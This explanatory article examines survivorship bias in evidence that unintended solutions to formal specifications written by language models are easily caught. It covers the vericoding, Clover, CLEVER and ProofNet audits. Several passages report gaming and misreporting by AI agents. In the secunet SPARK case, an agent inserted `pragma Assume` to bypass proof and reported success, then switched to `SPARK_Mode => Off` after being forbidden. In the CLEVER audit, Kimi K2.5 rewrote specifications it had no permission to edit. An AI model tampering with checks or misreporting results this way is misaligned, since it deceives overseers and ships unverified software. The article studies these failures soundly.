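# Survivorship bias in evidence that unintended formal solutions are easily caught

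## What an unintended formal solution is and what it means to catch one

An unintended formal solution is a program or mathematical proof that satisfies a formal specification but does not do what the person who wrote the specification wanted. Such solutions arise in formal verification, which uses computers to prove that software or a mathematical argument meets a precise written requirement. Large language models now write many of the programs and proofs in this field, and researchers have reported cases in which a model wrote something useless that still met the requirement. Many of these cases are easy to recognise, such as a program that only returns an empty list. Whether they justify treating the problem as minor depends on how many other cases nobody recognised.

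### Specification, proof and verifier

A specification is a formal statement of what a program, proof or system must satisfy. For a program, it usually gives the types of the inputs and outputs, some preconditions on the inputs, and some postconditions on the result. Its language has an exact grammar and meaning, so a computer can reason about it. The intent is what the author wanted, usually stated in ordinary language, which is looser. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A formal postcondition must specify which result is correct.

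A proof is a text in the same formal language that derives, step by step, the claim that the program meets its specification. The claim covers every permitted input, not only those that somebody tested. A verifier is software that checks whether a solution satisfies its specification. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant in which people or models write statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Dafny and Verus are also verification tools, and they use an automatic solver for much of the reasoning. The reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel's check is as reliable for a long, ugly proof by a language model as for one by a mathematician.

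However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the Lean kernel as a trust boundary that certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the informal problem. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs, using the example of the postcondition "ensures true", which any program satisfies. Published statements can also fail to match the problem. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof about a problem of Paul Erdős, reports that an existing public Lean version of the problem was subtly incorrect and that its own statement was checked by hand.

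A verifier cannot do better than this, because it receives only formal objects and intent is not among them. Someone could write the intent down formally and have the verifier compare the two texts, but the second text would be another specification and could contain the same mistake. This happened in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. Part of its test asks a model to write a specification from a description in ordinary language and then prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER and found arguably erroneous references in 80 of the 161 tasks. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. In three runs, a model's specification passed the equivalence test because it contained the same error as the reference. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification, meaning the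 only independent source of right answers.

### Task LC0033

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, printed the example of the empty list. Vericoding is their word for having a language model write a program together with its proof, starting from a formal specification. Their task LC0033, which they took from CLEVER, was meant to sort a list of integers and remove the duplicates. The task file includes a sample list in which 5 appears twice and 3 appears three times, with the expected result [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], so one copy of each repeated number should stay. With `l` for the input and `result` for the output, the specification required:

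```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)
∧ List.Sorted Int.le result
```

In words, a number x is in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The result is also in ascending order.

The model returned the empty list for every input. No number is in an empty list, so the left side of the "if and only if" is false for every x. Every number occurs zero times in an empty list, so the right side is also false, which makes the equivalence true. An empty list is also in order, since it has no two members that could be out of order. Lean correctly accepted the proof, which took a few lines.

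The fault lies in where `result.count x = 1` stands. Its evident purpose was to forbid repeats, but it refers to the output, so leaving a number out of the output makes the right side false and thereby excuses the omission. The empty list is only the extreme case. Any selection from the input's distinct numbers passes, provided that it is in order and free of repeats. For the sample list, with its six distinct numbers, 2⁶ = 64 different outputs satisfy the specification, and one of them is the intended one. A correct version takes the count out of the equivalence:

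```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l)
∧ (∀ x ∈ result, result.count x = 1)
∧ List.Sorted Int.le result
```

If the input contains a 5, the result must now contain a 5, so the empty list fails for every non-empty input. Moving the brackets alone would not have been enough. If the count were outside the equivalence but still under the first "for all x", the clause would require every integer to occur exactly once in the result, which is impossible for a finite list.

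The same mistake occurs in other tasks. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every common element to be in the result, so the empty list also satisfies it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check that measures whether a specification rejects altered outputs revealed the gap.

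### Four kinds of defect

If S is the set of solutions that satisfy a specification and I is the set that meet the intent, a faithful specification has S = I. Unintended solutions are the members of S outside I, so a solver can exploit a defect in the specification only if the defect allows such solutions. Mathematicians face the same defects in theorem statements, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one.

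A specification is too weak if S contains all of I and more, as in LC0033. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives another example, a task about pairs of numbers with no common factor. A model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows (3, 6). A precondition that is too strict also allows incorrect programs. Misu and colleagues show a specification for a method that swaps the case of letters and returns all other characters unchanged. The specification's precondition excluded characters such as "+", so a program could do anything with those and still verify.

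A vacuous specification is the extreme case, because every solution satisfies it trivially. The simplest form is a missing postcondition. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications that older tools and language models had generated for existing Java code, and found that 22.7 per cent had no postcondition. Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain word, but the formal definition of a period made this impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

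A false or unprovable specification leaves S empty. One CLEVER reference specification required the length of a list to equal n even for negative n, which no program can satisfy because a list can't have negative length. A milder problem is a specification that is too strict but that some solutions still meet. It rejects some correct solutions, but every solution it accepts is intended.

Finally, a specification can describe a different task from the intended one, so that S and I overlap only in part or not at all. Another CLEVER reference reversed a cipher's shift and so specified decryption where the description asked for encryption. A solver that satisfies such a specification produces an unintended program without taking any shortcut. The program may look substantial, so a reviewer looking for trivial code would have no reason to question it.

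A solver can exploit all of these except, normally, the false specification, which blocks the proof. The CLEVER audit gives some support for the difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 13 of 17 references whose errors weakened them, against 21 of 64 with other errors, in a comparison that Sosso and colleagues call exploratory. (A program that verifies against a weak reference may still be a good program, so these counts show where a solver could get through and leave open how often the result was wrong.)

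A failed proof can also be a sign that the specification is wrong. *Vero* (2026) reports that specifications no program satisfies can survive human review and then come to light when an agent attempts a proof. But this sign is easy to misread. During the work behind *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalisation of statistical learning theory, an agent kept restructuring its failed proofs of three statements until a human constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false.

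In some cases, however, a false or unsatisfiable formalisation can help a solver succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts a proof of the negation as a solution, so that false conjectures remain solvable tasks. Under that rule, a statement that is false only because of a slip in the formalisation could offer an easy success. CLEVER's equivalence test has a similar gap because it treats any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent, and Claude obtained two passes that way.

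### Loopholes, exploits and tampering

A loophole is a defect in a specification that would let an unintended solution pass, whether or not anyone has used it. An exploit is an unintended solution that a solver produced by using a loophole. LC0033 had a loophole as soon as its author wrote the clause, but there was no exploit until a model returned the empty list. If the model had instead written a program that sorts the list and removes the duplicates, that program would also have satisfied the specification, and the loophole would have gone unused. The number of loopholes found by auditing specifications can therefore differ greatly from the number of exploits found by collecting strange solutions.

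Calling a solution an "exploit" implies nothing about the model's motive. The LC0033 task, as Bursuc and colleagues print it, has no plain-language description, and they withheld unit tests from the models. The model had little information about what was wanted besides the faulty clause, and the empty list was a correct answer to the task it received.

Tampering, by contrast, makes the verifier report success without a valid proof of the author's specification. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a programmer assume a falsehood. Bursuc and colleagues scanned submissions for both. A solver can also change the statement it has to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a specification it had no permission to edit. Verifiers also have bugs. In Lean versions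 before 4.20.0, the command `apply?` could report success for a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to that bug.

To guard against tampering in high-risk settings, Lean's developers recommend writing the statement in a trusted environment, then giving the statement and proof to a separate tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and checks it again. That procedure would not have stopped the empty list, because its proof is genuine and its statement is the one the author wrote. Catching it takes a person or a check that compares the solution with what the author intended. The sample list in the task file could serve as such a check, but the verifier ignores it.

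### Catch rates and false alarms

To catch an unintended solution is to flag it as unintended, whether through a human reader, a test or a second model. An unintended solution that passes every such review and check is an escape. Reviewers also flag good solutions by mistake, which makes four outcomes possible. The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 solutions that a verifier has accepted:

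| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 30 (caught) | 10 (escapes) | 40 |
| Intended | 48 (false alarms) | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of unintended solutions that the review flags, here 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of intended solutions that it flags, here 48 of 960, or 5 per cent. The share of accepted solutions that are unintended is 40 of 1,000, or 4 per cent. These quantities can vary independently, so the catch rate alone is not enough to judge how far to trust the solutions that pass the review. If users discard every flagged solution, 922 remain, of which 10, about 1 per cent, are unintended. If 400 of the 1,000 had been unintended, with the same catch and false alarm rates, the review would have missed 100 of them and passed 570 intended solutions, so about 15 per cent of the remaining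 solutions would be unintended.

The CLEVER audit gives real counts of this form, but for specifications rather than solutions. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of 81 defective tasks and 8 of 80 sound ones. The agent built on Kimi flagged 62 of the defective tasks and 1 of the sound ones. Such counts need a reference label, the verdict that the scorer treats as the truth. Here it came from runs of Claude, which Sosso and colleagues inspected and the CLEVER team then reviewed. A task with a defect that all of them missed would be counted among the 80 sound ones. The 76 of 81, about 94 per cent, is therefore an apparent catch rate, meaning the share of items *labelled* defective that the check flags.

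Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some selection, when the selection depends on the property being judged. An exploit enters a published collection only after somebody has recognised it, so every entry was caught, whatever the true catch rate, and the collection doesn't show how many exploits escaped.

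## The argument that unintended solutions are a minor nuisance

An incomplete record does not show that many unintended solutions escaped. Someone who considers them a small problem can accept that published collections hold only recognised cases and still argue as follows:

1. People and automated checks caught the documented unintended solutions quickly and cheaply.
2. The documented cases are representative of all unintended solutions.
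3. The labels behind the reported rates are correct.
4. The tasks in the studies resemble the tasks that matter.
5. The unintended solutions that still escape do little harm.

If all five premises are true, ordinary checking is enough, and people find and fix unintended solutions like any other bug.

This version of the argument is reconstructed from several works, none of which states all five premises. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) comes closest in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. He calls a wrongly formalised lemma a "minor speedbump" and expects such errors to be discovered during a project. Anyone who extends that judgement from one lemma to the whole problem also has to assume the remaining premises.

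The premises support different factors in a simple product. Suppose that a verifier accepts N solutions, that a share u of them are unintended, that reviewers catch a share c of those, and that each escape costs h on average. The expected harm is then

N × u × (1 − c) × h.

Premise 1 supplies a high value of c for the cases on record. Premises 2 and 3 allow a reader to take that value as the true catch rate, premise 4 extends u and c to other tasks, and premise 5 keeps h low. The argument can still hold when one factor is weak if another is small enough. For example, if an escape does almost no harm, a poor catch rate matters little. A critic therefore has to show that the misses are numerous or harmful enough to matter, which is harder than showing that reviewers miss some.

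### Automatic blocking and manual inspection

The largest body of evidence for premise 1 comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who also published the empty-list example. They ran 55,397 experiments, each giving one task to one model. The model received a file with gaps and returned text to fill them. A script searched that text for known ways of bypassing the verifier, and the verifier then checked the completed file. If the text failed either check, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total.

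Bursuc and colleagues scanned for placeholders such as `sorry` and guarded against models that rewrite the postcondition as "ensures true". They also anticipated a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in a later one so that the verifier ignores the specification in between, but no model tried it. Once somebody has written a script to detect such tricks, scanning another solution takes almost no effort. However, Bursuc and colleagues built their script from known bypasses and strategies they noticed during the experiments, so it makes detection easy only for tricks that somebody has already recognised.

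They then read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source. The paper gives no total, but the benchmark has eight sources in Dafny, eight in Verus and nine in Lean, so they read at most 25 × 5 = 125 outputs. The specification was too weak in roughly 9 per cent of cases and a poor translation of the original in another 15 per cent. For 125 outputs, that is about 11 and 19 cases. If the outputs were a simple random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 5 to 15 per cent for weak specifications and about 10 to 23 per cent for poor translations.

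The sample counted every combination of language and source equally, not in proportion to its number of solved tasks. The largest source, FVAPPS, with 4,006 Lean tasks, accounts for about a third of the tasks that at least one model solved but at most 5 of the 125 inspected outputs. Bursuc and colleagues describe its specifications as weaker than the others and more open to trivial solutions. The share of weak specifications among all solved tasks may therefore be higher than 9 per cent.

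Many of the defects are easy to see. One task asked for the convolution of two lists, an operation that combines them into a third list, but its only postcondition fixed the length of the result, so any list of the right length would have passed. In another, a model translating from Dafny to Verus filled in missing definitions with placeholders. A function for splitting text into lines always returned the word "dummy", and the test for valid input always returned true. A reader who knows the language needs perhaps a minute to spot either problem.

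The inspection found no cheating beyond what the script had caught. This is reassuring about tampering but is little evidence about unintended solutions, because the inspectors did not count a trivial answer to a weak specification as cheating. They describe the models as correctly giving trivial solutions in such cases. They do not report how many of the roughly 11 solutions to weak specifications failed the intent. The 9 per cent is therefore a rate of loopholes, and the rate of exploits could be much lower. The inspectors also consider the defective tasks perfectly valid, only different from the intended ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark of proving ability, since a different task can still test proving, but not for somebody who needed the convolution.

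### Clover

Comparing outputs with intent by reading them takes people's time, so it would help to automate the comparison. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) compares three texts: the code, its annotations (the preconditions and postconditions, here in Dafny) and its docstring, a description in ordinary language. A solution has to pass all six of its checks. One is ordinary verification of the code against the annotations. In each of the other five, OpenAI's GPT-4 rebuilds one text from another, and *Clover* compares the rebuilt text with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new annotations from the docstring alone, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the existing ones.

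A check of this kind should catch the empty list. Asked to sort a list and remove duplicates, a competent model would write a postcondition requiring the output to keep one copy of every number in the input. No tool could prove that postcondition equivalent to the faulty one, so the solution would fail the check.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 60 small textbook programs that they had written and checked by hand. With one attempt at each check, it accepted 45 of the 60. With up to ten attempts it accepted 52, or 87 per cent, so even then it raised a false alarm on 8 correct programs. They attribute most of the failures to incorrect or imprecise reconstruction, with invalid Dafny syntax from GPT-4 as a frequent cause. They also made four incorrect variants of each program, 240 in all, and chose the alterations so that Dafny alone would accept every one. The six checks together accepted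 none. The following table gives the number of variants, out of 60 in each row, that three of the checks and the whole set rejected with ten attempts:

| Altered text | Docstring to annotations | Annotations to code | Code to docstring | All six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 54 | 3 | 54 | 60 |
| Annotations, weakened | 60 | 16 | 0 | 60 |
| Annotations and docstring, both weakened | 30 | 21 | 43 | 60 |
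| Annotations and code, still consistent with each other | 60 | 27 | 40 | 60 |

The second row is closest to the empty-list case. Sun and colleagues designed the check from annotations to code to detect annotations that are too weak, yet it rejected only 16 of 60. A likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote the usual program despite the incomplete description, as a human programmer might. The check from docstring to annotations rejected all 60, because the docstring still contained the missing requirement. When Sun and colleagues weakened the docstring as well, the same check rejected only 30. The method as a whole still rejected all 60, but only because different checks rejected different variants. In one of those checks, GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing, and Sun and colleagues say this judgement "skews towards acceptance" and often overlooks omissions.

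Two further experiments tested Clover on errors that nobody had planted. In the first, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations from each docstring, with 20 tries per program. It produced at least one correct answer for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those and never accepted an incorrect one. The second used MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that people had translated from Python. Clover could not handle 17, 15 because they needed auxiliary functions and 2 because their docstrings did not determine a unique output. It accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected 9. Sun and colleagues inspected the results and judged all 24 accepted programs correct and 6 of the 9 rejected ones incorrect. In 5 of the 6, the docstring contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth the postcondition was too weak.

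This is good evidence that an automated check can catch many unintended solutions, though it also raises some false alarms. It does not show that the check catches all of them. Even in a random sample of errors, zero misses in 240 would be consistent with a miss rate of about 1 per cent, and these errors were deliberate alterations of single-method programs with precise docstrings, not a random sample.

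Later work has extended the idea but has not settled how well it catches errors elsewhere. Sun and colleagues reported that Clover accepted 36 of 41 correct programs in a preliminary test with Verus, but they gave no results for incorrect ones. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, used a formal equivalence score instead of comparison with a reference answer, and found that leading models still had great difficulty writing verifiable code. Comparisons that depend on a model's judgement seem to be the weak part. In *Verus-SpecGym*, language models acting as judges missed 26 per cent of the specification failures that the benchmark's own evaluator caught.

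### Verified security software

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, offers evidence from larger programs. At the German security company secunet, he had AI coding agents write cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for formal proof. The software came to about 77,700 lines, and SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 obligations. Several defects remained after the proofs, and other checks then caught them.

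One defect was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. A routine that encodes messages always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest of FrodoKEM's parameter sets but wrong for the larger ones. Philipp compared the program's output with official known answers, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. The output matched only for the smallest set, which exposed the defect. GNATprove's proof was still correct, because for FrodoKEM it covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflow and access outside an array.

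Another defect was in an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. SSH derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove again proved every obligation, and the opening exchange with another computer appeared to work because that stage does not use the derived keys. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

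In a third incident, the agent tampered with the verification while writing ML-KEM, another key-agreement method. It could not prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a claim without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Philipp then prohibited this use of the command, and the agent began excluding code from proof with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

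These cases support the claim that unintended solutions take little time or money to catch. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in model fees. Those hours include review, so they presumably cover finding the problems just described in all three modules.

They also show why the unintended solutions caused little trouble. Cryptographic standards come with official test answers, and OpenSSH was available as an independent program to test against. A company writing its own accounting program usually has neither. Its agent could write the tests too, but Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both code and tests. Unintended solutions are also harder to block automatically in a working system than in a benchmark. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post, describes a test program for 26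 tasks that rejects any submission using `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Philipp could not ban the second because parts of a real program, such as its network connections, need it, so he relies on written instructions and human review.

### Why a short specification can be cheaper to check

Philipp concludes that people should compare the specification with the standard and leave the proof to the machine. This can save a lot of work. A suitable specification for a program that sorts a list needs two clauses, one stating that the output is in ascending order and the other that it is a rearrangement of the input. Those clauses stay the same whether the program has ten lines or a thousand. A reviewer with a verifier only has to read them and confirm that they express the intent, instead of reading the program and considering how it behaves on every possible input.

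One careful reading of a faithful specification also covers solutions by any number of models. The vericoding study compared nine models, so a reviewer could have read one specification instead of up to nine programs and their proofs. Mathematics has more extreme cases, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which Bursuc and colleagues mention. Its statement fits on one line, and its proof fills more than a hundred pages.

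The saving depends on the specification being much easier to understand than the solution. Bursuc and colleagues note that in many existing benchmarks the specification sometimes repeats an implementation of the algorithm, so a reviewer still has to check a program. Long helper definitions also reduce the saving. Errors can be hard to spot even in short specifications, as the single misplaced condition in the empty-list task shows.

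A specification can also be short because it leaves out most of the intent. Philipp proved full functional correctness for a few components with simple mathematics, such as hash functions and the AES cipher. For the network protocols and the post-quantum methods, he mostly proved only the absence of run-time errors. A reviewer could read and approve that requirement in seconds without learning whether FrodoKEM encodes messages correctly. To catch the defect by reading, the reviewer would have had to compare the specification with the whole standard to find what was missing, which takes a long time.

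### The self-correction claim

Tao's example suggests that people may not have to review every specification. In PrimeNumberTheorem+, a collaborative project to formalise results about prime numbers in Lean, one task was to prove an inequality needed in a later argument. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated the inequality into Lean. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, proved it very quickly.

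The Lean version was wrong because it used division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder, where the author had meant ordinary division. Under that rule 3/2 equals 1, so n^(3/2) became n. Tao says he was probably at fault for not reviewing Copilot's translation carefully enough, since it looked right and Lean had accepted its form. A contributor submitted a repaired statement, and Tao approved it, deleted the old proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality. The project lost one proof and some time, but Tao still thinks automated tools save time overall.

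He adds that somebody would have found the error eventually even if nobody had noticed it at this point, because a later proof in Lean can use only what an earlier lemma states. If that proof needs a bound involving n^(3/2) and the lemma gives one involving n, the proof will normally fail, and whoever is working on it will look at the lemma. The badly stated lemma can waste effort this way, but if the later proof succeeds anyway, the kernel has still checked every step, so the later theorem is true as stated.

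This is a strong reason to worry less about intermediate statements, and it also applies to programs. When one program calls another, verifiers such as Dafny check the caller using the specification of the program it calls. The faulty specification in the empty-list task doesn't guarantee that sorting keeps every number in the input, so these verifiers could not verify a program that depended on this.

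However, Tao says the error corrects itself only "so long as" the project has formalised the statements of its final theorems correctly. No later proof in the project depends on a final theorem, so no proof would fail if its statement were wrong. The definitions in the statement need the same care. Software meets this condition less often than mathematics, because many programs have no complete top-level specification. In Philipp's SSH program, nobody had specified that the derived keys must follow the standard, so no later proof could fail on the swapped values.

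The incident is also weaker evidence than the general claim needs. Tao says the error *would* have come to light when somebody applied the lemma, which implies that somebody noticed it earlier by other means. Self-correction is therefore only a prediction in this case, although one with a sound basis in how Lean works. Tao also describes a drawback of automation that could make such errors more common. A human who formalises a lemma may notice that it is suspiciously easy to prove or oddly stated, whereas an automated tool may prove it without flagging either.

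### Premises that these cases leave untested

This evidence gives premise 1 reasonable support, although only Philipp reports hours of work, and his figure does not separate review from other supervision. There is weaker support for the assumption that documented cases are representative of all unintended solutions. Sun and colleagues made most of their incorrect programs themselves, while Philipp and Tao could describe only errors that somebody had found. Later audits of accepted statements, such as the CLEVER audit, have found errors that earlier checks missed.

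Both groups of researchers also largely assume that their labels are correct. Bursuc and colleagues decided which specifications were too weak, and Sun and colleagues decided that the 24 programs Clover accepted were correct. Neither group reports an independent second reading that would show how often its judgement was wrong.

The evidence on whether the tasks resemble those that matter is mixed. The vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and each Clover program is a single method without helper functions. PrimeNumberTheorem+ and Philipp's collection are much closer to real work. But Philipp's experience is hard to apply to software without official test answers or an independent implementation, and he describes his SSH program and two of the other network programs as prototypes.

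None of these studies followed an unintended solution that escaped detection into use to measure the damage. Tao argues that a wrong intermediate lemma does limited harm when the final theorem is right. His argument doesn't cover a wrong final specification, and a program that satisfies one can go into use with a valid proof attached.

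## The record contains only the exploits that were found

Most documented cases of unintended solutions became known because somebody noticed something odd. Collecting cases this way ensures that every recorded case was caught, and it favors cases that were easy to notice. The argument that unintended solutions are a minor nuisance relies on the documented cases being a fair sample of all cases, but researchers did not draw them at random.

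### What selective recording does to the catch rate

Suppose that solvers have produced N unintended solutions and that reviewers catch a share c of them. Since only caught cases enter the record, the recorded share caught is

cN / cN = 100 per cent,

whatever the value of c. A list of 30 caught exploits could come from 40 exploits and a catch rate of 75 per cent, or from 3,000 exploits and a catch rate of 1 per cent.

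Some studies avoid this problem by fixing the total before anybody looks for errors. Sun and colleagues planted the errors in their test of Clover, so they knew how many there were. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful outputs, but their figure of 9 per cent for weak specifications includes only the weaknesses the inspectors recognised.

The cases in the record are also easier to catch, on average, than the cases outside it. Let p be the probability that a review detects a given exploit. The mean of p over all exploits, E[p], is the expected catch rate. An exploit with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter the record as one with p = 0.1, so the record in effect weights each exploit by its own p. In a large collection, the mean detectability of the recorded cases is therefore

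E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p],

where Var(p) is the variance of p across exploits. A variance is never negative, so this is at least E[p], and the two are equal only if every exploit is equally easy to detect. Statisticians call the effect size-biased sampling. It also appears when a school asks its pupils how large their classes are: the average answer exceeds the average class size, because large classes contain more pupils to ask.

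For an invented example, take 100 exploits, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1. After one review, a second team examines all of them again. The second team is equally good, so each exploit has the same p as before, and its luck on each exploit is independent of the first team's. The expected numbers are:

| | All exploits | Caught by the first team | Missed by the first team |
|---|---|---|---|
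| Easy (p = 0.9) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the second team | 50 (50%) | 41 (82%) | 9 (18%) |

If the second team tested itself on the published cases, it would report a catch rate of 82 per cent, when its true rate is 50 per cent. Among the exploits that the first team missed, it catches only 18 per cent. A second review that turns up little is therefore weak evidence that little remains, unless it uses a method that makes the hard cases easier to see. (With suitable assumptions, the overlap between two reviews can also serve to estimate how many cases both missed.)

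Survivorship bias probably also affects reports of how much time and effort people need to catch exploits, since exploits that are easy to detect usually take less time to recognise.

How much this bias matters depends on how widely p varies. If half the exploits had p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.7, the second team would catch about 81 per cent of the recorded cases and 80 per cent of all cases, a negligible difference. Writers may also prefer subtle examples to obvious ones, which would counteract the bias, but they can only choose among cases that somebody caught. Whether the documented cases are representative therefore depends on whether many exploits are hard to detect. The best evidence on this comes from re-audits of specifications or theorem statements that earlier reviewers had accepted.

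### Errors that expert reviewers missed

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took unusual care in preparing *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal into Lean by hand, then reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and inconsistencies with the paper. Several of them had long experience with Lean, and when a paper was unclear they asked its authors.

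After that review, the team ran three AI audits on each file, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors and suggested testing definitions on special cases or looking for an easy proof or disproof that would indicate a mistake. The team checked the findings by hand. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 11 papers, 22 per cent of the total, they found mistakes in the formalisation. For the remaining 7, the formalisers had copied the theorem correctly, but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption.

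The 11 mistakes are not enough to calculate the human review's catch rate, because Browning and colleagues do not report how many mistakes the reviewers had already fixed. If the reviewers had fixed 11 others, they caught half, and if they had fixed 99 others, they caught 90 per cent. Browning and colleagues do report who caught the slips in published papers. They list slips in nine papers, of which human reviewers caught those in two and the models caught the rest. They call nearly all of these slips trivial. For example, one theorem needs a set to be nonempty, and another fails when n = 2. Human reviewers may have passed over such slips because an expert reader, unlike a verifier, supplies the missing conditions without thinking.

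The 50 statements were also easier than average. The team started with the theorems that were simplest to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 needed only definitions that Lean's mathematical library already contained. Statements that require long new definitions leave more room for error.

The other large collection of research-level statements is *Formal Conjectures*, an open repository started at Google DeepMind. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, and outside experts audited the initial set before its release in May 2025. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 the repository held 3,604 formalised statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations.

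Dividing 511 by 3,604 gives 14 per cent, but this is not an error rate. One statement can need several fixes. For example, a graph-theory problem by Paul Erdős needed one change because its source had left out the word "induced", and contributors corrected other errors in the same statement in three further changes. One change can also repair several statements, and the count misses any wrong statement that nobody has noticed. The ratio also depends heavily on what one counts. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 fixed misformalisations among 7,559 statements, which is under 4 per cent, but those statements include more than 2,700 tests and supporting lemmas.

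A smaller audit of the same repository is more informative because it has a fixed denominator. The maintainers had frozen a set of 100 statements for comparing models, and after release they checked all 100, by hand and with language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements and call this a lower bound. Seven of the 14 had a slightly different meaning than intended but were still valid problems that were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove. Only 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of those allowed a trivial shortcut. This is fairly reassuring about loopholes, but the result may look somewhat better than it should, because 43 of the 100 statements were tests and supporting lemmas. Nearly all of those already have proofs in the repository, and a statement with a proof cannot be false.

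### Successive audits of ProofNet

ProofNet, released in 2023, is a benchmark of 371 undergraduate-level mathematics problems with Lean statements. Three groups have since used different methods to look for errors in it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used automatic checkers that search a statement for risky patterns, such as division without a condition that the divisor is nonzero, and try to find concrete values that make the statement false. A defect counts as certified only if the computer can prove it. In the original ProofNet, the checkers certified 5 defects, all by counterexample.

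*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports a more laborious correction. A person read all the statements, and an AI prover then tried to prove them. The researchers checked its proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw they had missed, and also searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. After three rounds, they had found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 32 per cent.

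The most recent audit, *Ground False*, combined provability checks in Lean, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review. It found that 204 of 367 ProofNet statements (56 per cent) were unfaithful. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 were not false but did not match the problem.

The three counts, 5, 118 and 204, are not strictly comparable. The groups may have examined different versions of the statements, and some of the rise may come from stricter standards. *Ground False* describes judgements of faithfulness as inherently subjective, and *SemantEq* (2026), using a somewhat different criterion, changed 102 human labels in a related benchmark from equivalent to non-equivalent. Whether a formal statement is false is much less subjective, and the gap between the methods is widest on that question. If the versions were similar, the automatic checkers certified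 about 5 of 104 false statements. The checkers need few resources to run, and each defect they certify is real, but they find only a small part of the defects.

Errors vary greatly in how easy they are to detect. A computer can find some in seconds, while others have survived several rounds of reading by people who were looking for them. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. The problem concerns inner product spaces whose scalars may be either real or complex numbers, but the Lean statement released with ProofNet covers only the complex case, so a proof of it leaves out the real case. Nothing about the statement looks odd, and the complex case is probably a sensible exercise by itself, so a reviewer could not rely on a counterexample or a suspiciously short proof to reveal the omission.

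The rates in other benchmarks vary just as widely. *Ground False* applied the same procedure to six of them and found that between 4.8 and 60 per cent of the reference statements in each were unfaithful. The paper attributes the range mainly to how carefully each benchmark's creators worked. A low rate is therefore achievable, but readers cannot assume it for a benchmark that nobody has re-audited.

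### Weak statements and false statements

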